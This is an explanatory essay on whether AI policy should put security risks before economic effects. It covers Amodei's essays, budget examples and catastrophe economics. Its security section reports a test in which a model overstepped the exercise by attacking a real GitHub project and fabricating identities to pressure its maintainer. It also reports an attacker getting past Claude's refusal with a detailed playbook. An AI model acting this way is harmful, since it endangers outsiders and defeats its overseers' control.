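# Security risks and economic effects in policy analysis of powerful AI

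## What are the security risks and the economic effects, and what does it mean to put one first?

Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) raises concerns about security and the economy. An AI system may act against people, or a criminal, a terrorist or a government may use one to harm them. Used peacefully, the same technology may speed up economic growth while eliminating jobs and concentrating wealth in few hands. Some analysts address security first and consider the economy only on the assumption that somebody has dealt with the security risks. Others start with the economy, or argue that neither set of concerns makes sense alone. The choice matters because governments and companies have limited money and staff, and a measure that reduces one set of problems can worsen the other.

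### Powerful AI and transformative AI

In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that outperforms leading human experts in most fields and works autonomously for long periods. It would run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, on separate tasks or together. The system would have no body, but it could do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and controlling laboratory equipment or robots.

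Economists more often write about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda for economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal take the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who added that the change would happen much faster than the Industrial Revolution. One threshold they record is 30% annual growth in real output, about ten times the industrial-age average.

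The first term describes what a machine can do and the second describes what happens to the economy, and either could occur without the other. Businesses adopt new tools slowly, so powerful AI might exist for years before it transformed the economy. Cheaper, less capable systems might transform the economy by taking over routine work without outperforming experts.

As of December 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fall short of Amodei's full definition of powerful AI, but they have already been used in real break-ins and surveillance. How to divide effort between security and the economy is therefore a question for current budgets and laws.

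### The three security risks

Security risks are those from AI systems acting against people, from misuse by individuals or small groups, and from misuse by states or large organisations. The most severe is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, though the cases so far have been much less serious.

A test in Britain gave a clear example of an AI system acting against people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in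 nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes one of these runs. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and made up identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the episode from a certain point, the model launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

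Nobody had asked for an attack on an outsider, so the case belongs here and not under misuse. It is less clear how much we can conclude from it about models in ordinary use. The institute found that the model often reasoned as if real targets were simulated, although it also carried on after the testers told it that the target was a real person. Such episodes also seem rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other break-ins, all in tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

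Misuse by individuals or small groups is different because the AI does what somebody wants, and that person means harm. Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers used AI tools against Mexican government agencies. *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reported the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, which said that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first objected that an honest security tester has no need to delete logs. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Gambit first described a single unknown user. Its later technical report, summarised in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records*, describes a small group that targeted nine agencies,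 and attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. These findings call for some caution, because Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both said they had found no sign of a breach, and Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

Amodei's deeper worry is that AI could help people kill. A person with the skill to make a biological weapon usually has long training, a career and much to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random usually lack the skill. An AI system that guides an untrained person through every step would make up for that lack. There is some evidence that terrorists are already turning to AI. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism counted 30 AI-assisted plots, which together caused more than 70 deaths. The count includes plots in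 which AI played any part, so it doesn't show how many would have failed without it. In one of them, a car bombing in New Delhi, the plotters' engineer had used YouTube as well as ChatGPT.

The best-documented recent case of misuse by a state comes from Mali. PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement* quotes Anthropic's account of a subscriber, probably a freelance consultant in Bamako, who used Claude as the main engineering tool for a national surveillance platform. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It identified speakers by voice, flagged people who used encryption and inferred secret meetings, and it was designed to bypass the court orders that Malian law requires. Amodei argues that autocrats have so far needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse.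 The Mali case is a small example of AI weakening that limit, because one person did the work of an engineering department.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it inferred who the users were. But the company has little to gain from publicising misuse of its own product, and the cases do not depend on its strongest models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos models, and that case concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities.

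### The economic effects

Economic effects are the changes that the peaceful use of AI causes in growth, employment, wages and the distribution of wealth. They include a factory closing because AI does its work more cheaply, but not a factory closing because hackers wrecked its machines, which is the result of a security failure.

Amodei thinks that economic growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible for a sustained period. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10%, about four years at 20%, and about 35 years at the roughly 2% typical of rich countries. When he wrote, data centres for AI already accounted for a substantial fraction of US growth. That growth came from building AI, but the larger forecasts depend on how people use it.

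Growth on this scale need not raise wages. Korinek (2024), in a research summary also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, explains that wages depend on how scarce labour is. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and labour earned little. Machines and factories then multiplied faster than the number of workers, so labour became scarce and wages rose with output. If AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, companies can multiply labour as they multiply machines, and labour loses the scarcity that made it valuable. Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated this. In their transformative scenarios, output grows more than tenfold in 20 years, or about 12% a year, while the total paid to workers rises for a time and then falls almost to nothing. In their "business as usual" scenario, wages keep rising. The collapse depends on the premise that machines come to do everything people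 can do.

Job losses are the effect most people would notice first. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, though he agreed that it was probably not doing so yet. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law calls for much the same general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field can normally move to another. Amodei worries that AI could take over all three at once, which would remove that option. The usual reply is that economies have absorbed larger shocks, since 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and hardly any do now. Amodei accepts this history but doubts that it will repeat itself, because displaced farmers moved into factory work that machines could not yet do, and AI may be good at the new jobs too.

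Amodei distinguishes inequality as such from the concentration of economic power, meaning wealth held by so few people that they can control government policy and others lose their leverage. He compares current fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of US output in his day, equivalent to about $600 billion now. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei made the comparison, before most of AI's economic impact. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers reaching a combined value of around $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions.

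### Matters that belong to both groups

This division sorts problems by their cause, either hostile action or peaceful use. Sorting them by the harm they do would move several important ones to the other category.

Suppose a gang uses AI to empty accounts at several large banks. This is a security risk if classified by its cause, which is misuse by a small group. But the harm would be economic: lost savings, frozen payments and perhaps a run on banks the gang didn't attack. A finance ministry would have to deal with most of it.

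Concentrated wealth is an economic effect that can also be treated as a security risk. It can arise through lawful business, without an attacker, but Amodei lists it with AI takeover and government repression as a way for people to lose control of their future. He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing people's work, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. Korinek describes a related danger, that rising inequality could weaken democracy and so let inequality rise further.

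Military power depends on the economy more directly, because an army needs tax revenue, factories and chips. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips to China, since chips are the tightest bottleneck on powerful AI. His reason is security, but the policy is a trade restriction, so chipmakers lose sales. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* describes a smaller example of the link between military power and trade, in which a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European goods with possible military uses. The purchases were ordinary commercial transactions except for their purpose.

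Economists have sometimes grouped security risks with economic effects too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list questions about geopolitics, concentrated power and AI safety alongside questions about growth and wages.

### Five meanings of "first"

When somebody says that security comes first, the claim can mean at least five things.

In the weakest sense, putting one first means discussing it first. A writer has to begin somewhere, so placing a chapter on security before a chapter on jobs doesn't commit anyone to a view about which should take priority.

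Conditional analysis means studying one question while explicitly assuming that another has been solved. Amodei does this in his essay when he turns to the economy and proposes to "put aside security risks or assume they have been solved". An economist who works this way describes what would follow if security held, without claiming that it will hold or that it matters more than the economy.

"First" can also refer to time, meaning that work on security starts or finishes before work on the economy. It can refer to resources, meaning that security receives more money and attention than the economy. The strongest meaning is lexical priority, under which no economic gain can make up for any loss of security. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, economic benefits would decide between two policies only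 if the policies were exactly equal on security.

These meanings are easy to confuse, but a single budget can put security first in some of them and not in others. A government might have $1 billion to divide between biosecurity, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The official in charge puts biosecurity in the opening chapter of her plan. In the chapter on retraining, she assumes that no engineered epidemic occurs, because an epidemic would upset every employment forecast in it. She pays for the screening in January and starts the courses in the autumn. Security therefore comes first in exposition, as a conditional assumption, and in time. But it does not get the larger share, because she gives biosecurity only $200 million and retraining $800 million, since screening costs far less than teaching hundreds of thousands of people.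 Nor does it have lexical priority, because she refuses an adviser's proposal to move another $50 million from retraining to biosecurity, which would lower the chance of an epidemic by a minute amount.

A colleague who believed in lexical priority would have moved the $50 million, and would have kept moving money as long as doing so reduced the risk at all. Even he would not necessarily want security to get the larger share. If the useful biosecurity measures ran out at $200 million, he would propose the same budget as hers, and they would discover their disagreement only when somebody invented another measure.

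## Why do some analysts take security before the economy?

Amodei's essay of 26 January 2026 is the clearest recent example of an analysis that takes security first. He had been warning for years about AI-assisted bioweapons, systems that escape human control and widespread job losses (Fortune, 2026). In the essay, he arranged these warnings in a definite order and attached an assumption to almost every step.

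### The adviser's five questions

Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that powerful AI will arrive within one to two years, and a very strong chance that it will arrive within a few. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine that around 2027, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. The reader, as national security adviser of a major state, has to decide what to worry about.

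The adviser first asks what the country intends. If it is hostile, it might dominate the world through weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing. If the geniuses instead follow instructions, like mercenaries, she has to ask whether terrorists could hire some of them. She also has to ask who controls the country, because a dictator or a rogue company that had built it could use it to seize power.

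She turns to the economy only after these threats. Even if the country posed none of them and simply traded with its neighbours, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate the world's wealth in few hands. Her last question is about indirect effects, such as advances in biology that change human life faster than societies can adapt.

Amodei repeats this order in the body of the essay, usually setting the earlier risks aside before he discusses the next. He opens the discussion of terrorism by supposing that nobody still fears AI acting on its own. He sets aside all the security risks before he turns to the economy, and everything before the indirect effects when he reaches them. The exception is the seizure of power, which he discusses without assuming that terrorism has ended.

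This method lets Amodei answer people who believe that AI will be harmless as long as it is obedient and criminals can't get hold of it. He can grant both conditions and still show that mass unemployment might follow.

The thought experiment doesn't justify putting security before the economy, because that order comes from the adviser's job. A finance minister who received the same news would probably ask about wages and tax revenue first, and might leave questions about war to another department.

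### What the order commits Amodei to

Security clearly comes first in exposition, and the economic part is conditional analysis. The text gives much less support to anything stronger.

Amodei doesn't discuss the risks in order of importance. He covers terrorism before powerful actors seizing control, yet says that people should probably worry substantially more about the latter. The economy's place near the end is therefore weak evidence of how serious he thinks it is. He closes by saying that all the risks need to be dealt with at once, and none of his economic proposals, from real-time data on job losses to more progressive taxes, has to wait until the security problems are over. He also doesn't divide a budget between security and the economy.

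Giving security lexical priority, so that no economic gain could justify any loss of security, would conflict with most of what Amodei says about regulation. He wants rules for AI companies to impose no more burden than necessary, partly because such rules can destroy economic value and partly because the people who doubt the risks may be right. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Someone who gave security lexical priority could accept that exemption only if it did not reduce safety at all. Amodei also rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he thinks it leads to a backlash. He would accept much stronger rules if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

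Some critics want security ranked more strictly above the economy. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei tells people to take the possibility of extinction seriously but warns them against anything too costly. Mowshowitz considers this a serious fault, but it is also good evidence that Amodei weighs safety against its cost.

He comes closest to ranking security strictly above the economy when he discusses selling advanced chips to China. He compares the commercial case for these sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Even here, he also disputes the size of the commercial benefit. He argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever happens, so selling it American chips would not make it dependent on them.

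### Economic problems inside the security argument

Amodei departs from his assumption in part of the economic discussion. He fears that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society" and take away citizens' influence over government. He counts this same loss of control as a security risk when a government causes it by force.

AI companies come up in both the security and the economic analysis. When Amodei discusses who might seize power, he ranks them as a threat behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they run the data centres, understand the models best and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users. The valuations he foresees for the industry would presumably make it easier for a company to seize power if it wanted to.

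The ties between companies and government are a more immediate difficulty because they affect whether anyone will solve the security problems. Data centres account for so much of US growth that the government has a reason to keep AI companies investing, and the companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the government. Amodei believes these incentives make companies reluctant to criticise the administration and make the administration hostile to regulating AI. Yet his security plan depends on regulation, because he believes that the least responsible companies can endanger everyone however careful the others are, and that only legislation can deal with them. An economic boom could therefore block the laws that security requires, and an analyst who studied the boom on the assumption that security was already solved would miss this connection.

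Amodei adds that societies may have to face the other dangers amid public anger, and perhaps civil unrest, over job losses and concentrated wealth. It still makes sense to ask how AI would affect wages if it posed no security risks. The next section sets out a formal test of whether the answer remains useful once those risks are included.

### How the order changed during 2026

In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which covers five areas of policy in this order: regulation for public safety, macroeconomics and taxation, scientific innovation, the powers of the state, and geopolitics. In January he had put the last two before the economy. He also dropped the assumption that the security problems were solved. The assumption is unnecessary in a list of policy areas, because a legislature can work on several bills at once.

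The June proposals still treat security risks and economic effects unequally. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. Job losses are not one of these areas, so a model that put a million jobs at risk could still be sold if it passed the tests.

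Anthropic proposed three tiers of measures for job losses, according to The Decoder, which expand as unemployment rises. At around 5% unemployment, the government would provide wage insurance, training subsidies and a capital account for every child at birth. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. If unemployment passed historic highs, it would introduce new taxes and redistribution such as a universal basic income. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company also committed an initial $200 million to a fund that will support research trials and evaluate promising public policies.

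Security measures would thus apply before a model's public release, while the heavier economic measures would wait until people had lost their jobs. This order makes sense if a security failure is harder to undo than a rise in unemployment. However, the lowest tier of economic measures could start almost at once, because unemployment of 5% is common in ordinary years.

Amodei also limits this caution to AI itself. For medicines that AI helps discover, he worries more about regulators delaying progress than about them missing a danger, and he wants them to prepare for faster approvals.

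In January, Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and hoped at most for a slight moderation. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He lists the risks in roughly the same order as in January: loss of control, misuse, and then economic disruption. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliable could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet.

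*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, and its opening examples of danger are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This is the strongest version of "security first" in Amodei's writing, but it puts safety ahead of new capabilities, not ahead of economic policy. Governments could introduce wage insurance while new models are delayed. The delay would also postpone economic growth from those models, and a later section considers whether it is worth it.

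### Others who put safety ahead of jobs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear weapons. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue first that a country that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

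This plan treats the economy mainly as a source of national power, and effects on individual workers as a secondary concern. It also tolerates large economic losses, since destroying a rival's data centre also cuts off its peaceful customers. But it doesn't rank security above the economy as a whole, because a country with a weak economy couldn't carry out the plan.

Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who held a similar post under President Biden, put safety ahead of jobs in a joint *New York Times* article in May 2026. Their agreement suggests that the ranking can appeal to both parties. Buchanan's view isn't entirely independent of Amodei's, since Amodei thanked him for comments on a draft of the January essay. A Project Syndicate column from the same year, *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, complains that companies and governments are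 following the opposite order.

### Severity

The simplest reason to put security first is that security failures could kill far more people than unemployment would. Amodei thinks that an AI-assisted biological attack could cause millions of deaths. He also discusses mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to break mirror life down, so in the worst case it could spread until it crowded out all other life.

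However, comparing harms requires considering their probability as well as their size. Suppose that the United States faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an engineered epidemic that would kill ten million Americans. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year. US agencies value reductions in risk at about $10 million per expected death prevented, so the expected loss is about $100 billion a year. Employees' pay makes up roughly half of an economy of about $30 trillion, so a 1% fall in pay would cost workers $150 billion a year. On these invented numbers, the fall in pay is the larger problem, although much of the lost pay would go to others as profit. If the chance of the epidemic were one in a hundred, its expected cost would be $1 trillion a year, making it the larger problem.

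Amodei writes that nothing in his essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. He would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as it became widely possible, because many violent people lack the patience for months of laboratory work and an attacker might infect himself. He worries about the risk added up over several years and millions of people. That is a good reason to take precautions, but he doesn't give the probability an official would need to decide how much retraining to give up for them.

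### Irreversibility

A better reason is that some security failures can't be undone. A government that sets unemployment benefits too low can raise them next year, but it can't recall a pathogen that has spread around the world. Amodei observes that the wish to kill as many people as possible has to arise only once. He makes a similar argument about autocracy, that citizens may never be able to remove a government that doesn't need people to run its surveillance and weapons. A country's lead in AI might also become permanent if each generation of systems built the next and the leader kept pulling further ahead.

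Amodei himself gives the most effective reply to the argument that economic harm, unlike a catastrophe, can be corrected later. In June he warned that powerful AI could leave the economy stuck in a state of very fast growth and very high inequality that might be "very hard to unstick". Raising taxes on the rich would require votes, and by then the rich might have most of the political influence. The argument therefore holds for a spell of unemployment, but it may fail for entrenched wealth.

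Many security failures are reversible. Programmers can repair software after a break-in, and a bank can restore accounts that thieves have emptied. Security measures can also be hard to undo. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state, which would be just as hard to remove if its founders had only wanted to stop terrorists. Irreversibility is a good reason to put irreversible harms first, whatever their cause. The worst security risks are among those harms, so putting security before the economy is a reasonable approximation, but it will rank some reversible security failures too high and some irreversible economic harms too low.

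### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined severity and irreversibility in a single rule, which he called maxipok. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he proposed that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule rests on the number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives, which is 10^16 on the lowest of his estimates. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, would therefore save an expected 10^8 lives, a hundred times as many as saving a million people.

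Taken literally, maxipok comes very close to lexical priority, because even the smallest improvement in humanity's chances of avoiding existential catastrophe would outweigh any ordinary economic gain. The official's colleague in the earlier budget example could have been following it. But Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since preventing such a catastrophe is not the only thing that matters morally.

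In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), another philosopher, David Thorstad, challenges this arithmetic. Suppose that humanity faces the same probability *r* of extinction in every century, and that each century it survives has the value *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Eliminating the risk for this century alone would raise the value to *v*/*r*, a gain of *v*. With a risk of 20% a century, for example, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. An extra century is worth a great deal, but far less than 10^16 lives.

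Bostrom's enormous numbers apply again if the risk is high now but will then stay very low for a long time. Amodei assumes this when he describes a technological adolescence, a dangerous passage that leads to a safer adulthood. He gives reasons to think that humanity can get through the next few years. But Thorstad's argument requires the danger to stay low for thousands of years after that, which is harder to show.

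Maxipok's priorities also don't match the division between security and the economy. The theft of Mexican government data did not come close to threatening humanity's survival, so the rule gives no reason to put preventing such thefts ahead of preventing unemployment. But if concentrated wealth could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the rule would put a wealth tax in the same class as a defence against engineered viruses.

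### Security as a precondition of prosperity

Thomas Hobbes made an argument for security that doesn't depend on extinction. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that without a government strong enough to keep the peace, people can't rely on keeping what they produce, so they don't farm, build or trade, and there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". The same reasoning applies to AI. A company won't build a factory that hackers can wreck, and savers won't use a bank that criminals can empty. On this argument, there will be no gains from AI to share without security, so the question of how to share them can wait.

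Amodei offers a more hopeful version of the argument for putting security first. He suggests that once people have AI systems they can trust, the systems can help them restructure markets and anticipate other problems. Solving security would then make the economic problems easier, and he describes his economic proposals, including higher taxes, as ways to gain time until that happens. His argument leaves open who would be instructing the systems by then. If a handful of companies owned the systems, those companies might not use them to spread wealth more widely.

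Hobbes's argument establishes that an economy needs a minimum of security, but not that additional security is always worth more than additional income. The United States and Western Europe grew rich during the Cold War while the threat of nuclear war remained. Once a country has the minimum, spending more on security leaves less money for other things. Security also depends on the economy, because taxes pay for police, armies and cyber defences. Hobbes himself did not separate security from the economy very sharply. He wrote that the safety a ruler owes the people includes the "contentments of life" as well as bare survival, and that the state should support those who can't work instead of leaving them to private charity.

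In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue used the precondition argument against ranking security above the economy. He calls a right basic if people need it in order to enjoy any other right. Physical security qualifies, because the right to hold a meeting is of little use to someone who will be beaten up for attending. So does subsistence, which Shue defines as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. A starving person can't make much use of the right to meet either, and may have to give it up to whoever controls the food. If security comes first because everything else depends on it, then subsistence must rank alongside it.

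The traditional answer is that security only requires other people to refrain from violence, while subsistence requires them to pay for something. Shue denies this, because protecting people from violence takes police, courts, prisons and the taxes to fund them. He adds that people can lose their subsistence because of what others do, not only through bad luck. In his example, a landowner who grows black beans for a poor village signs a contract to grow flowers for export instead. The price of beans rises and some families can no longer feed their children properly, although nobody has attacked them or broken the law. The economic effects of AI could also come about through ordinary business decisions.

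But Shue's argument covers only part of what people fear from AI. A graduate who can't find work in consulting still has food and shelter in a country with decent unemployment benefits, so her case doesn't rank with physical security. The argument applies fully to poor countries without a safety net, and to Korinek and Suh's scenarios in which total wages fall almost to zero. Even there, it supports a guaranteed income more directly than a guaranteed job. It also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's plan to expand help with basic needs when unemployment reaches about 10%, because on Shue's account a person's claim to food doesn't depend on how many others are out of work.

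## When can the economy be analysed as if security were solved?

An economist can set security aside and still rank economic policies correctly, as long as none of them changes the chance of a catastrophe. Simple algebra shows why this condition matters.

### A test for separate analysis

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe and *G* the value of the economy without one, and assume the economy is worth zero after a catastrophe. The expected value is then (1 − *p*)*G*. Someone who assumes that security is solved compares policies by *G* alone. If every policy leaves *p* unchanged, the factor 1 − *p* is the same for all of them, so the policy with the highest *G* also has the highest expected value, whatever the value of *p*.

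In an example with invented figures, *p* is currently 5% and *G* is 100, so the expected value is 95. One proposal would let companies release AI systems sooner, with fewer checks, and another would make them test for longer.

| Policy | *G* | *p* | (1 − *p*)*G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 5% | 95.00 |
| Earlier release | 102 | 8% | 93.84 |
| Longer testing | 99 | 3% | 96.03 |

Earlier release is the best policy and longer testing the worst when ranked by *G* alone, but ranking by expected value reverses the order. An analyst who assumed that security was solved would therefore approve earlier release, which is harmful, and reject longer testing, which is helpful. The 2% gain from earlier release would justify a rise in *p* to about 6.9%, but not to 8%.

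Many economic policies can probably be analysed as if security were solved. For example, a choice between two retraining courses is unlikely to noticeably affect the chance of an engineered epidemic. This approach is more doubtful for taxes on AI companies, subsidies for data centres and limits on chip exports, because these policies affect how fast companies build powerful AI and who gets it. Later sections examine these effects.

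A value of zero is appropriate for human extinction, but most catastrophes would leave something of value. If the remaining value is *L*, the expected value becomes (1 − *p*)*G* + *pL*, and the economist also has to check that the policies don't change *L*. Suppose that banks, hospitals and power companies all save money by moving to the same AI provider, which raises *G* from 100 to 101. An attack on that provider would do much more damage, so *L* falls from 40 to 10. With *p* still at 5%, the expected value drops from 97 to 96.45.

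### Why the security budget still depends on the economy

Two problems are separable if the best policy on each is the same whatever anyone does about the other. When economic policies don't affect *p*, the best economic policy doesn't depend on security, because the policy with the highest *G* is best whether *p* is 1% or 20%. But the best security policy can still depend on economic policy, because the value of reducing *p* grows with *G*. Cutting *p* by one percentage point is worth 1 when *G* is 100 and 2 when *G* is 200.

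Suppose a security measure costs 1.5 and cuts *p* from 5% to 4%. If *G* is 100, the measure lowers the expected value from 95 to 94.56, so it isn't worth buying. If *G* is 200, it raises the expected value from 190 to 190.56. An official who ignored the growth forecasts could make the wrong choice.

This depends on the measure having a fixed price, as DNA order screening roughly does. Other measures cost a share of output. If the measure took 1.5% of *G* instead, it would not be worth adopting however large the economy, because 0.96 × 0.985 is less than 0.95. Deciding whether to spend a share of output on security doesn't require a growth forecast, at least when there is only one possible catastrophe and an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to everybody.

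### Several catastrophes at once

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin of the London School of Economics and Robert Pindyck of MIT dropped both of those simplifications. They asked which of several dangers, such as bioterrorism, nuclear terrorism and a deadly virus, a society should pay to eliminate. They assumed that the dangers are independent, so removing one doesn't change the chance of another. Even so, they found that a government can make serious mistakes if it compares the costs and benefits of each measure separately.

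Willingness to pay measures the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. It is the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to eliminate the danger. The cost is the permanent tax on consumption needed to fund prevention. The result also depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 2, the utility of consuming an amount *C* is −1/*C*. Cutting consumption from 1 to a half then lowers utility by one unit, and cutting it from a half to a quarter lowers utility by two.

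In the simplest numerical case, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are certain to happen by some later date. Each would halve consumption, so together they would reduce it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and later. Society would be willing to pay up to 40% to prevent just one, so each measure looks worthwhile on its own. But total utility is −5 if society prevents neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it prevents one, and −4.73 if it prevents both. The best policy is to prevent only one, because people who have already given up 35% of their consumption feel the loss of another 35% much more.

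A second danger can also make the first worth preventing. If only one of these catastrophes threatened, society would pay at most 33% to prevent it, which is less than the cost. The other catastrophe raises that figure to 40% because it would leave people poorer and less able to bear a further loss.

For the general case, in which catastrophes strike at random and can recur, Martin and Pindyck sum up their rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *w* be the willingness to pay to prevent a catastrophe and *τ* the cost, both as shares of consumption. For γ above 1, they convert these into utility:

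*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − γ) − 1

*K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − γ) − 1

The government should choose to avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score, which is (1 + the sum of the *B*s) divided by the product of the (1 + *K*)s. Costs multiply because each new tax falls on people already made poorer by the others.

One of their examples has three dangers, with γ equal to 2. Preventing the largest costs a third of consumption, and society would pay half. Preventing either of the smaller ones costs a fifth, and society would pay three eighths. The rule gives these scores:

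| Dangers prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Largest only | 1.33 |
| Largest and one smaller | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

In this example, a government that could prevent only one danger should choose the largest. If it started there and then considered the others one at a time, it would also prevent one of the smaller dangers and then stop. It would miss the best choice, which does not include preventing the largest danger. This counts against a natural reading of "security first", that a government should commit to removing the worst danger before it considers anything else. However, the difference between 1.39 and 1.41 is small, and the costs in the example are so high that even the best choice takes 36% of all consumption for ever.

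Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real dangers, using probabilities they describe as speculative. They estimate that preventing bioterrorism would cost 3% of consumption, and that society would be willing to pay up to 4.7% if γ is 2 and 7.9% if γ is 4. Yet under the rule, society should prevent bioterrorism when γ is 2 but not when γ is 4. A higher γ makes people more anxious to avoid bioterrorism but also more reluctant to pay another tax, and preventing a climate catastrophe is then a better use of the money.

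Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works if γ is exactly 1, and it works well enough for a few measures that are small compared with the economy. The $1 billion budget for biosecurity and retraining in the earlier example is about 0.003% of US output, so the official can assess its parts separately without much error. But many small measures together can cause the same problem as a few large ones. If society faced many identical dangers, and preventing each one were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, it should prevent only 17 of them when γ is 2, and only six when γ is 4.

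The problem would also become separable if both costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck consider this a less reasonable way to treat costs. That treatment may suit a slowdown in AI better than it suits a sea wall, because the cost of a slowdown is largely lost growth.

The rule also applies to projects that might bring sudden gains, such as basic research. A government considering two vast programmes, one to speed up AI and one for biological defence, therefore has to assess them together, even if neither would affect the other's chances of success.

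### Catastrophes that kill

In the 2015 model, catastrophes reduce consumption but kill nobody, so the model omits the main harm from a pandemic. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on the survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, added deaths to the model by using the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. In their main estimates, this value is seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With that value and a γ of 2, a catastrophe that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a permanent 26% fall in everybody's consumption.

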